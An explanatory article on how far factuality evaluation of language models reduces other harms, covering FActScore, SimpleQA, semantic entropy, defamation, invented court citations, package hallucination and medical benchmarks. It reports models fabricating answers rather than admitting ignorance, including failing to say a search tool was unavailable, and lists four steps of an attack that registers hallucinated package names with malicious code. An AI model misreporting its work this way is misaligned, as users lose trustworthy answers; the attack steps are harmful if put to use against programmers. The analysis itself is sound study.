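# Which harms of language models factuality evaluation reduces and which need separate measures

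## What does factuality evaluation measure, and how could it affect other harms?

A language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Likely text is often true, but not always, and a model can produce a falsehood as fluently as a fact. Factuality evaluation tests models for such falsehoods. Researchers collect answers or longer texts from a model, compare the claims in them with a reliable source or with the model's other answers to the same question, and report how many are supported. Developers use the results to choose between models, retrain them, or build filters that block or correct an answer before anyone reads it.

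Besides making false statements, a language model can cause harm by revealing someone's address, insulting users or writing propaganda on request. Only some of this other harm works through false claims, so a developer who eliminates false claims may also prevent a good part of it or almost none. The effect depends on how often each type of harm involves a false claim and on what the developer does after finding one.

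### Terms

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Agreement of a model's claims with the facts of the world, as far as reliable sources establish them | A model names Ottawa as the capital of Canada. |
| Faithfulness | Agreement of a model's claims with a given text, whether or not that text is true | A user supplies a document that places the 2024 Olympics on Mars, and the model, asked what the document says, answers "on Mars". |
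| Hallucination | A false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact | A model praises the stock of a Hong Kong bookshop that does not exist. |
| Misinformation | False or misleading content that spreads, whatever the intent (disinformation, if someone deceives deliberately) | Parents pass on a chatbot's made-up cure for measles. |
| Privacy leakage | Disclosure of personal information to someone who should not receive it | A chatbot gives a stranger a woman's correct home address. |
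| Toxic output | Text that insults, threatens or demeans a person or group | A user asks for plans for tomorrow and gets a string of slurs. |

The Olympics and bookshop examples come from *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of hallucination tests, which also includes an example of a factual error that is not a hallucination. A model whose training data ends in September 2023 names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Games. By late 2024 that answer is wrong, but it matches the training data. *HalluLens* therefore counts it as a failure of factuality and not as a hallucination, which it defines as output that conflicts with the training data or the user's input. The two failures also have different remedies. Abstention (the model says that it does not know instead of answering) prevents hallucinations but adds no knowledge, while recent documents can give an outdated model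 the facts it lacks.

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 first authors, of whom 23 thought that researchers should keep hallucination separate from expressed uncertainty, and four had done so in their own work. A "hallucination rate" may therefore be a poor measure of harms such as defamation, because it may count admissions of ignorance, which defame nobody, together with confident falsehoods.

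### Checking a text claim by claim

Longer texts mix truth and error, often within one sentence. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, found such a mixture in 40% of ChatGPT's sentences, which makes the sentence too coarse a unit for grading. Their method works on atomic facts, short statements that each carry one piece of information. Take this invented biography:

> Ada Verrin is a Danish chemist. She taught at Aarhus University from 1992 to 2010 and won the Holm Prize in 2001. She has epilepsy.

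1. Split the text into claims. There are eight: Verrin is Danish; she is a chemist; she taught at Aarhus University; she started there in 1992; she left in 2010; she won the Holm Prize; she won it in 2001; she has epilepsy.
2. Look up each claim in a chosen source, say an encyclopedia article about Verrin. The article confirms six of the claims. It gives 2008 as the year she left Aarhus, and it contains nothing about her health.
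3. Divide the supported claims by all claims: 6/8, or 75%.

A model's FActScore is the average of these fractions over the prompts the model answers. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, uses the same procedure.

The two claims failed for different reasons. The source contradicts the departure date and doesn't mention the epilepsy, but both claims are labeled "not supported". Min and colleagues deliberately measure whether a source that users trust supports a statement, not whether the statement is true in some absolute sense. If the epilepsy claim is true, as it may well be, the problem is that the model has published a stranger's medical history, and the score doesn't distinguish that from a wrong date.

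The method also assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that the source does not contradict itself, and that all claims count equally. The last assumption is a problem for measuring harm, because a wrong retirement year lowers the score as much as a false report of a criminal conviction.

FActScore does not penalize a model for what it leaves out. If a model scores 75% on one biography, 100% on another, and declines to write a third, its FActScore is 87.5%, because the average excludes the declined prompt. A model can therefore raise its score by answering fewer prompts or sticking to a few safe facts, so Min and colleagues recommend reporting the abstention rate and the number of claims with the score. Omissions within an answer don't lower the score either. In one of their examples, a biography of Mary I of England, the statements are accurate, but the text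 ends with her exclusion from the succession and never explains how she was restored to it. That omission is innocent, but a writer can also palter, which means deliberately creating a false impression by selecting and arranging true statements. Min and colleagues warn that their measure may not suit writing that contains intentional or implicit deception.

Human checking cost them about $4 per biography, so they also built an automatic version, in which a program retrieves Wikipedia passages and a language model checks each claim against them. The best variants came within two percentage points of the human score. However, a checker can get the average nearly right while misjudging individual claims. On ChatGPT's biographies, a checker that used the small LLaMA model was 0.4 points from the human score, while one that used ChatGPT was off by 6.8 points, even though it was more accurate on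 single claims. The ChatGPT checker's mistakes were mostly unsupported claims that it accepted, while the LLaMA checker's mistakes tended to cancel out. Cancelling out is fine for ranking models but doesn't help in a filter, where every mistake lets a falsehood through or blocks a good answer.

ChatGPT's score fell from 80% to 16% as the subjects of the biographies became more obscure. These 2023 scores are out of date, but the pattern still matters because claims about obscure people are the hardest for readers to check.

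### Short questions, with abstention counted

Single questions are much easier to grade. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions, each with an answer that two people reached independently. A language model compares each response with that answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. *Cortex* (2026) still uses this scheme, with instructions to mark as "not attempted" any response that admits ignorance, refuses, or is too vague to make a factual claim.

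Separating wrong answers from missing ones changes which model looks better. In the 2024 results, GPT-4o answered 38.2% of the questions correctly, got 60.8% wrong and skipped 1%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% right and 36.1% wrong, and skipped 35%. GPT-4o is ahead on accuracy alone. Wei and colleagues also describe a score that gives one point for a correct answer, nothing for an abstention and minus p points for an error. With p = 1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is ahead, with −7.2 points per hundred questions to GPT-4o's −22.6. For most harms, the penalized score is more informative than accuracy because it reflects how many false statements reach a user.

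The penalty also sets a threshold for guessing. A model that is right with probability q scores an average of q − (1 − q)p points by answering, which is positive only if q exceeds p/(1 + p). At p = 9, answering raises the expected score only if the model is more than 90% likely to be right. Training a model on such a score therefore pushes it toward abstention, and choosing p means deciding how bad an error is compared with an unhelpful reply.

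One of SimpleQA's sample questions asks for the full name of the woman a British linguist married in 1985. This is a fairly harmless question about a public figure, but it shows that the test rewards accurate personal facts like any other accurate facts. A model that declines to answer for privacy reasons gets the same mark as one that declines because it lacks the answer.

TruthfulQA, an older test, uses expert-written questions to measure how far models repeat misconceptions about health, law, finance and politics (Augenstein, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023, *Factuality Challenges in the Era of Large Language Models*). Bang and colleagues consider it saturated because its questions are now in training data. They also found wrong reference answers in it.

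### Disagreement among repeated answers

All of these tests need somebody who already has the right answer. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, do without one. They put the same question to a model ten times, with some randomness in how it picks its words, and sort the answers into groups by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" form one group. Then they measure how widely the answers scatter over the groups. In its simplest version the measure is

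SE = −Σ p(C) log₂ p(C)

where p(C) is the share of the answers that fall into group C.

*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (Li, Dai and Li, 2026) illustrates semantic entropy with a question about the capital of Canada. If a model answers "Toronto", "Montreal", "It's Vancouver" and "The answer is Toronto", the answers form three groups by meaning, with shares of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and the semantic entropy is 1.5 bits. If it answers "Ottawa" every time, in whatever wording, the entropy is zero. High entropy suggests that the model is making things up, and a developer can then have the system decline the question, warn the user or search for a source.

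Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, Farquhar and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.790. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 would be a coin toss and 1 would be perfect. Plain entropy over wordings, which treats "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different answers, reached 0.691. (An AUROC of 0.79 doesn't mean that a filter catches 79% of errors. How many it catches depends on where the developer sets the cut-off, and a stricter cut-off also blocks more correct answers.)

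In the Canadian example, a model that answers "Toronto" ten times out of ten also has an entropy of zero, so it passes even though the answer is wrong. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method targets arbitrary errors and does not help with consistent ones that a model learned from its training data. Li and colleagues tested one small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on a standard set of reading questions and found that all ten answers were identical for about 12% of its hallucinations. They then trained the model to vary its phrasing more, which raised the AUROC on those questions from 0.705 to 0.759 at best. This improved detection, but many consistent errors still went undetected.

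Kim and colleagues ran into the same blind spot when they re-evaluated 14 hallucination methods. The errors that survived every rephrasing of the question were hard to detect and the hardest to fix, even with outside knowledge. Worse, the detectors flagged answers that openly expressed uncertainty more often than they flagged confident errors. (Readers who compare the papers should watch out for "confabulation". Farquhar and colleagues use it for errors that change from one attempt to the next, Kim and colleagues for errors that never go away.)

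### How much of another harm does a factuality filter remove?

Suppose a developer runs every answer through one of these checks and blocks whatever it flags. Let r be the filter's recall, the share of false answers that it catches. Let P(false | harmful) be the share of harmful answers, of some given kind, that contain a falsehood. If the filter leaves true answers alone, a harmful answer disappears only when it contains a falsehood and the filter catches it, so

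share of the harm removed ≈ r × P(false | harmful)

This example applies the formula to invented numbers. A model gives 1,000 answers, and 100 of them contain a falsehood. Five answers are defamatory (they damage someone's reputation with a false claim), so all five contain a falsehood. Ten are toxic, and four of those contain a falsehood. Twenty disclose private facts, and two of those contain a falsehood. The filter's recall is 0.8.

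| Harm | Harmful answers | With a falsehood | Expected number blocked | Share removed | Share removed by a perfect filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defamation | 5 | 5 | 4 | 80% | 100% |
| Toxic output | 10 | 4 | 3.2 | 32% | 40% |
| Privacy leakage | 20 | 2 | 1.6 | 8% | 10% |

Better detection can bring the developer closer to the upper limit in the last column but not past it, because the other 18 private disclosures are entirely true.

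The filter removes 8% of private disclosures, which is no better than random deletion. It blocks 80 of the 1,000 answers, and deleting 80 at random would also remove 8% of the private disclosures on average. This is because, in this example, falsehoods are as common among private disclosures as among answers in general (one in ten). The filter removes four times as much toxic output as random deletion would, and ten times as much defamation.

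Real filters also block some true answers, which is why the "≈" is there. If this one wrongly flagged 5% of the 900 true answers, it would block 125 of the 1,000 answers in all. The share of private disclosures removed would rise to 12.5%, which is still what deleting 125 answers at random would be expected to remove.

The assumption that recall is equal across harms is shakier, because the filter may catch false accusations less reliably than false dates. If a model has learned a widespread rumour about a politician, it may repeat the rumour identically every time, and semantic entropy will be near zero. With a recall of 0.4 on defamatory claims, the filter in the example would stop two of the five instead of four, whatever its overall recall. A checker may also find nothing to compare a claim with when the claim is about someone who appears in few sources.

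Checks against a source flag any claim the source doesn't support, even a true one, as the epilepsy claim showed. A filter based on these checks therefore catches harmful claims at a rate of P(unsupported | harmful). For private facts, that could be far higher than P(false | harmful), because encyclopedias don't usually print people's diagnoses or home addresses. A strict filter might therefore stop many leaks. But because it isn't designed to protect privacy, it would also pass any private fact that appears in the source and block a great many harmless truths that don't.

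### Blocking, correcting and retraining

The formula holds for blocking, but it can fail for correction, which keeps the answer and replaces the false part with a true one. Suppose a stranger asks where a certain woman lives, and the model makes up an address. The false address may send someone to the wrong house, but it does not reveal where she lives. A system that replaces it with her real address makes the answer more factual but also leaks private information.

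In the invented example, suppose five of the 100 false answers gave wrong home addresses of this kind, in addition to the 20 disclosures. A system that finds and corrects 80% of them would add four disclosures, raising the total from 20 to 24, while blocking the same answers would add none. Correction also does little to reduce toxicity, since an answer that contains an insult and a wrong date still contains the insult after the date is corrected. For defamation, however, correcting works about as well as blocking because the harm lies in the false claim itself.

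Like blocking, abstention keeps any claim, true or false, from reaching the user. The formula does not apply to retraining a model or switching to another one, because the new model writes different answers rather than filtering a fixed set. It can produce more or less toxic text or private information for reasons unrelated to the falsehoods removed, so the effect on these harms can only be determined by measuring them before and after the change.

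### When the definition decides the answer

The share of misinformation that a factuality filter removes depends partly on how misinformation is defined. If the word covers only false content, then P(false | harmful) equals 1 by definition, and the filter removes misinformation at the full rate r. The FFT benchmark, for example, classifies misinformation under factuality. If the word also covers misleading content, P(false | harmful) is lower. Suppose 50 answers each leave readers with a false belief, 30 through a false sentence and 20 through paltering (misleading with true statements). A filter with a recall of 0.8 catches 24 of the 30 false answers, which is 80% of the misinformation under the narrow definition and 48% under the wide one.

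Both definitions can appear in one document. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor et al., 2021) introduces its chapter on misinformation with harms from "false or misleading information", and adds that an answer can also do harm by omitting something critical. A few pages later, where it contrasts misinformation with disinformation, it describes misinformation simply as false. What a result about "misinformation" means therefore depends on which definition the researchers used.

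Augenstein and colleagues distinguish falsehoods that well-meant systems produce by accident from the deliberate use of models for scams, fake news sites and the like. SimpleQA measures how often a model makes mistakes on factual questions, which its developers trained it to answer correctly. This error rate gives little indication of what the same model will write when a user asks for a convincing lie.

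### Two early views

Weidinger and colleagues sorted 21 risks into six areas and put toxic language, private information and misinformation in three different ones, partly because the harms have different origins. Toxic language comes in large part from training text that contains it. Misinformation arises because a model learns which statements are common, and frequency is a poor guide to truth. Privacy leaks happen because the training set contained private data, and they belong to an area defined as involving *true* sensitive information. The remedies they propose for leaks are therefore unrelated to accuracy. They suggest curating the training data better or using differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that no single record can influence the model much. They cite the South Korean chatbot Lee Luda, which gave out names, addresses and bank account numbers from its training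 data and led to a class-action lawsuit against its maker. These details came from real people's data, so a fact-checker would have had no reason to flag the correct ones.

They also warn that a measure against one harm can make another worse. For example, reducing toxic speech can lower a model's performance for some social groups. Later classifications still separate the harms, though not always in the same way. *Large Language Model Safety* (Shi, Shen and colleagues, 2024) puts privacy and toxicity under a model's misalignment with human values, and misinformation campaigns under misuse by people. Separate categories don't strictly require separate tools, since multi-category detectors check for several of these harms at once.

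*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) argues that standards to keep AI systems from stating falsehoods would have wide benefits. People who believe a system's false statements act on mistaken beliefs. People who are wary of false statements but can't identify them have to distrust the true ones too, which makes the system much less useful to them. The standards would help both groups, and Evans and colleagues expect the gains to extend well beyond individual errors, to fraud, propaganda, scientific work, trade and elections.

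The argument that truthful models could help stop scams has two parts. First, a swindler can't make a truthful system lie to the victim. Second, a swindler who uses an untruthful system instead will lack a certificate of truthfulness, and if certificates are common, its absence is a warning that the victim's own software could act on. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on certification and wide adoption. A good benchmark score alone doesn't give the victim this protection.

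Evans and colleagues also want to enforce only a narrow kind of truthfulness, the avoidance of falsehoods, which is roughly what the tests above measure. A *broadly* truthful system would also avoid misleading people with true statements (paltering), be clear, and be open about the limits of its knowledge, but they consider that standard too vague to enforce. They do think narrow truthfulness could lead to the broad kind, because a listener can ask the system a follow-up question, such as whether a trusted third party would call its last statement misleading. If the statement was misleading, a system that never states falsehoods must admit it or decline to answer. Narrow truthfulness might therefore reduce paltering, if the system is truthful about its own statements and someone asks.

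They concede that truthfulness has a drawback for privacy. A lie sometimes protects a secret, such as a whistleblower's identity, and a truthful system can't tell one. They propose that the system consistently refuse to comment instead. An assistant that denies an illness when there is none, but declines to comment when there is one, reveals the illness by declining. This proposal fits the view of Weidinger and colleagues more than it conflicts with it, since a rule about when to stay silent is a privacy measure that truthfulness alone doesn't provide.

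Neither work measured how often harmful output contains a falsehood. Weidinger and colleagues illustrate most of their risks with invented dialogues, and Evans and colleagues describe standards that did not yet exist. The two works differ on how people respond to a more accurate model, which the formula leaves out. Weidinger and colleagues argue that a model that is right 99% of the time may be more dangerous than one that is right half the time, because people will rely on it. Evans and colleagues accept that greater trust could lead to rare, large harms, but argue that many small harms may still add up to more than a few big ones, and that people can take extra precautions when the stakes are high.

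The 99% model makes one fiftieth as many mistakes per answer as the 50% model. It causes more total harm only if people rely on it more than fifty times as much, counting both how often they act on its answers and how much is at stake each time. That is hard to imagine for trivia but more plausible for medical advice, since hardly anyone would act on a source that is wrong half the time, and a great many people might act on one that is nearly always right.

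## Which harms come directly from false statements, and have they fallen?

Some harms, such as defamation and invented legal citations, occur only when a statement is false. For these harms P(false | harmful) = 1, so the share that a filter removes depends only on its recall. Recall in turn depends on having a reliable reference to check claims against. Lawyers have databases of court decisions and programmers have registries of software packages, but nobody keeps a complete list of true statements about private people or of sound medical advice.

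### Defamation

In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights group. After several failed attempts, he got a summary that accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) explains that ChatGPT made up the accusation. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025), this appears to be the first lawsuit over defamatory chatbot output. In May 2025 the court ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

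Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) attributes the ruling to ChatGPT's warnings about inaccuracy and to Riehl's admission that he had not believed the summary. Riehl sat on the foundation's board and already knew that chatbots hallucinate, as Goldman (2025), in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, recounts. The court also held that Walters had shown neither fault by OpenAI nor any damages. Each of these reasons was enough by itself, so a plaintiff whose readers did believe a chatbot's accusation could still lose. (Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian whom ChatGPT falsely described as a child murderer, complained to a data protection authority instead.)

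A factuality test would count the accusation against Walters as one error, even if a thousand employers had read and believed it. The damage a false accusation does depends on who reads it and whether they believe it, which the test doesn't measure.

Checking the summary's faithfulness by comparing it with the complaint would have caught the error, without requiring any knowledge of Walters's life. Measuring semantic entropy might also have caught it, if ChatGPT had accused different people of different things on each attempt. A system that can't open a document could also decline to summarize it.

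### Invented court citations

Models also make up court decisions, complete with party names and page numbers, and some lawyers paste them into filings without looking them up. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public list of the resulting rulings, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It includes cases where a court has found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material, and generally leaves out mere allegations. On October 10, 2026, the list had 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them from the United States, according to the legal software company Vaquill (2026).

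AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a judge who fined a lawyer $1,000 and ordered three hours of training on AI, but still granted part of the lawyer's motion. Charlotin told AFP that lawyers sometimes win despite the hallucinations because they were right on the merits. But Judge Linda Kevins of New York warned that invented citations waste the time and money of the court and the opposing party, and may damage the reputation of the judges named on the fake opinions.

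Looking up each citation in a database of decisions would catch nearly all the invented cases, but somebody has to read the decision to tell whether the filing misdescribes a real case. An amended court rule that UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites requires filers to verify both that their authorities exist and that they have cited them accurately.

Search alone doesn't solve the problem either. Many legal research tools use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system searches for documents and the model answers from them. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in such tools. Even when the search finds the right decision, the model can report a holding that the decision doesn't contain.

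### Names of software packages

Programmers save work by installing packages, ready-made pieces of code that they download by name from a public registry. If a model recommends a package that doesn't exist, the installation fails and the programmer loses a few minutes. But on most registries anyone can claim an unused name. *PackMonitor* (2026) describes how an attacker can exploit this:

1. Put many programming questions to popular models and collect the package names in the answers.
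2. Pick out names that don't exist but come up often.
3. Register those names and upload malicious code under them.
4. Wait for a model to recommend one of them to somebody who installs it.

Spracklen and colleagues used about 40,000 programming questions to collect over a million package recommendations from 16 models, according to *PackMonitor*. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026), which extends this research to Rust, reports that their study and other early work found that the rate of invented package names depends on the model, its size and the programming language.

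*Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) gives newer figures for eight models, some of them very small. On average, 24.7% of the Python package names they recommended were invented. With RAG, the figure was 11.5%. One small model, with about 1.5 billion parameters, produced 48,330 invented names out of 100,896. The strongest commercial models are much larger, so these rates may not apply to them. With DoLa, an existing method of choosing words that was designed to make models more factual, the average rate rose from 24.7% to 32.3%.

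Checking at first mistakenly treated the names of parts of Python's standard library as invented. Those parts don't need to be in the registry, and counting their names as invented overstates the average rate by 7.6 percentage points.

Looking up each name in the registry is easy and catches every invented name until an attacker registers one. The package then exists, so the lookup succeeds and the checker no longer counts the recommendation as false. A developer can guard against this by using a copy of the registry from before the attack or by rejecting new packages with no track record, but rejecting new packages is a security check rather than a factuality check. Semantic entropy is also a poor defense, because attackers look for names that a model repeats, and repeated errors have low entropy.

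### Medical advice

Medical advice fits this group less well, because it can harm a patient even when every sentence in it is true. For instance, it may leave out a warning sign or be given without finding out whether the patient is pregnant. A checker can still compare each claim about a dose or a drug interaction with a clinical guideline.

HealthBench, a test that OpenAI developed, grades answers to health questions against lists of criteria, which reward useful content as well as accuracy. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results for a version aimed at clinicians, HealthBench Professional. GPT-6 Astra scored 64.7, GPT-5.6 Sol 60.5 and the older GPT-5.5 51.8. (A score of 64.7 doesn't mean that 35.3% of the answers were wrong, since an answer also loses points for what it lacks.)

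Long answers meet more criteria, so OpenAI subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. GPT-6 Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, which reduced its score from 68.2 to 64.7. GPT-5.5 wrote longer answers and lost 5.4 points. Longer answers therefore don't explain the improvement since GPT-5.5, but it is unclear how much of it comes from fewer false statements.

The next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, did worse on a related mental health benchmark. Its score fell from 58.7% to 53.3% because it rushed to answer instead of asking about the user's situation, according to the Chinese article *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (凤凰网, 2026). A claim-by-claim fact-check would not detect most of that decline.

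### Have measured error rates fallen?

Developers publish many of their factuality results in system cards, the reports on a model's safety and testing that accompany its release. The results mostly improve, but not with every model. In OpenAI's tests, the share of incorrect claims was 1.1% for GPT-5 Thinking, 1.5% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 0.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, according to AIgazine's *GPT-5.2 slashes hallucinations by 40%*. The share of responses with at least one major error rose from 7.3% to 8.8%, then fell to 5.8%. That last figure is 34% lower than GPT-5.1's but only 21% lower than GPT-5's, because GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5.

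OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on conversations in which users of earlier models had reported a factual error. It found that Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to repeat the error the user had reported. An advantage of this test is that it uses mistakes real people encountered. But almost any newer model will look better on questions chosen because older models failed them. If some of the reports came from users of Sol, then Sol was tested partly on questions it was known to have failed. OpenAI warns against reading the results as error rates in ordinary use.

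A model can reduce its errors by knowing more, by abstaining more or by searching the web, and common measures register these differently. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) uses AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge across many subjects. Its "hallucination rate" measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all questions that the model fails to answer correctly:

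hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + not attempted)

The denominator also includes any partly correct answers. By this formula, GPT-4o's rate on SimpleQA in 2024 was 98%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was 51%. The next table applies the formula to invented results for 100 questions.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Not attempted | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50 | 25 | 25 | 50% |
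| Knows more, guesses slightly more readily | 70 | 18 | 12 | 60% |
| Knows the same, abstains more | 50 | 5 | 45 | 10% |
| Same model with web search | 80 | 10 | 10 | 50% |

The model that knows more has a higher hallucination rate than the original but gives fewer wrong answers. Web search removes 60% of the errors without changing the hallucination rate. The rate helps show how a model behaves at the limits of its knowledge, but the number of wrong answers matters more for estimating harm.

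Models have clearly gained knowledge. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, by hugobowne, cites the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, which answered 70.2% of questions correctly on SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of SimpleQA. GPT-4o scored 38.2% on the original test in 2024. The two scores are not strictly comparable, but the gap is too wide to come from the revision alone. On a set of 100 hard questions, Mythos Preview got 60.1% right and said it was unsure on 12.9%. It got the other 27% wrong, so even a very knowledgeable model gave wrong answers about twice as often as it said it was unsure.

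Developers have gone in different directions on making models abstain more. According to 凤凰网's article, GPT-6.2 Astra has a hallucination rate of 59% on AA-Omniscience, up from 50% for GPT-6 Astra, while Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen have rates of 11% and 8%. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) also attributes part of an earlier Gemini model's gains to fewer hallucinations.

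Despite its higher rate, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra may give fewer wrong answers than its predecessor. This would be true if the share of questions it fails to answer correctly has fallen by more than 15% (because 50/59 ≈ 0.85). Its accuracy is second only to that of Claude Fable 5.2. But when it can't answer a question correctly, it is now more likely to make up an answer than to decline to give one.

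Anthropic describes a similar change in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1. The model abstains less than Mythos 5 and gives more correct and more incorrect answers, with a slightly lower net score. If it knows about as much as Mythos 5, its additional answers were right roughly half the time. That accuracy may be acceptable in a quiz, but it is too low for accusations of embezzlement.

A model that searches the web can answer questions it would otherwise get wrong, as the package study showed, but its answers then depend on the search working. OpenAI gave models tasks that would normally require a search while the search tool was unavailable, and counted how often they failed to mention that it was unavailable. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention it ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. But 凤凰网 reported that the rate of made-up answers after a search failure then rose from 7.58% to 23% with GPT-6.2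 Astra.

Models still occasionally get easy questions wrong. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) describes Humanity's First Exam, a Google DeepMind test that measures the share of easy questions a model answers correctly every time. The leading model scores 92.4%. A test that asks each question once would miss many of these errors, but a popular chatbot answers so many questions that some users will encounter them.

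### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace guessing to the way developers train and grade models. They show that a model's training objectives would lead it to make errors even if the training text contained none. For example, nothing else about a person reveals their birthday, so a model that hasn't learned the date can only guess. When they asked three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation, none gave the correct title or year.

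Further training could teach a model to admit ignorance in such cases, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual scoring discourages this. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for an error or an abstention. In the scoring formula for SimpleQA, this means the penalty for an error, p, is 0. The threshold for answering, p/(1 + p), is then also 0, so a model should guess whenever it has any chance of being right. A random guess at a birthday is right about once in 365 attempts, so on average it scores higher than abstaining.

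Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly without guessing. On the remaining 40, one model abstains while the other guesses and gets four right. If the score counts only correct answers, the model that guesses scores 64 and the one that abstains scores 60, even though the first made 36 false statements and the second made none. A developer who picks the model with the higher score, or trains toward that score, ends up with a model that guesses.

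Adding another hallucination test doesn't remove this incentive if dozens of better-known benchmarks still reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose changing how the main benchmarks are scored and stating the required confidence in each question. For example, the instructions could ask for an answer only above 75% confidence and announce a penalty of three points for an error. Guessing at lower confidence would then reduce a model's expected score, and testers could check whether the model changes how often it answers when the threshold changes.

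The arithmetic behind the scoring argument is correct, but it doesn't show how much of the guessing in current models comes from benchmarks. Users may also prefer confident answers, and developers may respond to that. Recent results suggest that publishing a penalized score isn't enough. Anthropic reported a net score for Mythos 5.1, but the model guesses more than its predecessor. OpenAI, where Kalai worked when the paper appeared, released a model with a higher hallucination rate a year later. But Google's low rates show that a capable model doesn't have to guess half the time when it lacks an answer.

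### Do fewer errors mean fewer people harmed?

A benchmark measures errors per question. The number of harmful incidents also depends on how many questions people ask and on how often somebody acts on a wrong answer:

harmful incidents ≈ answers × error rate × share of errors acted on

If the error rate halves while use triples and people check answers as often as before, incidents rise by 50%. If people check less often, incidents rise further.

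Charlotin's list gives some idea of what has happened in courts. In July 2025 it had 206 cases, nearly all of them since that spring, as Charlotin told NPR (2025). By October 2026 it had 2,184. A running total can only grow, so the rate of new cases is more informative. Even if all of the first 206 cases had appeared after April 1, 2025, that would be about two a day. From July 2025 to October 2026 the average was more than four a day, so the rate at least doubled while models became considerably more knowledgeable.

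Factors other than better models could explain the increase in fake citations. More lawyers may be using AI, judges may have become better at spotting invented cases, and a ruling can come months after the filing, so some of the later cases involve older models. Charlotin also told NPR that there were probably many more cases than the list contains, and a change in the share that comes to light would change the pace too. Still, the figures suggest that lower error rates had not yet brought the problem under control.

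The list provides little evidence of whether lawyers check less as models improve, as Weidinger and colleagues would predict, because it contains only failures and leaves out lawyers who looked up a citation, found nothing and deleted it. Walters's case shows how much checking matters, since the one person known to have read the accusation didn't believe it.

The best evidence that fewer errors help users is OpenAI's test on conversations with reported errors. If a new model no longer repeats a mistake that misled or annoyed an earlier user, the next person who asks the same question is better off. But people can report only the errors they notice, and unnoticed errors are the most likely to end up in a court filing or affect what medicine someone takes. A model could improve a great deal on reported errors without improving as much on unnoticed ones.

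Longer answers can also cancel out part of a gain in accuracy. If each claim is wrong with probability e, independently of the others, an answer with n claims contains at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ. At an error rate of 0.8%, that probability is about 8% for an answer with ten claims and 33% for a report with fifty. Someone who used to ask for short answers and now asks for long reports may therefore receive more documents containing errors, even from a better model. Whether this matters depends on the document. One invented citation is enough to get a lawyer fined, while one wrong date in a travel guide may not bother anyone.

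The remaining errors may also be concentrated where they do the most damage. On the part of HealthBench based on points doctors agree on, GPT-6 Astra scores 95.5, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. On the part with difficult cases, it scores 36.6, up from 33.1. These scores cover more than factual errors, but they suggest that most of the room for improvement is in the hard cases, which are more likely to come from people with unusual symptoms or several illnesses. An average over all health questions would give these cases little weight.

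For package names, the average can be especially misleading. Suppose a model invents 1,000 different names, most of them once and ten of them hundreds of times. If retraining removes 500 of the rare names, the number of different invented names falls by half, but the attacker's ten best targets remain. Blocking those ten would do more for security, as long as the developer finds them before an attacker registers them.

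## Does a more accurate model spread less misinformation?

A chatbot may spread misinformation by repeating a false story it found on the web, by arguing for a falsehood on request, or by paltering (misleading people with true statements). A more accurate model should repeat fewer false stories, since recognizing falsehoods is part of being accurate. But an accurate model can still argue for falsehoods on request or palter.

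### False stories in the news

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, regularly tests how the leading chatbots respond to false claims in circulation. Some of its prompts imitate ordinary people looking for news, and others imitate propagandists who want help spreading a claim. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that between August 2024 and August 2025, the share of prompts on which the chatbots repeated the false claim rose from 18% to 35%, while the share they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero.

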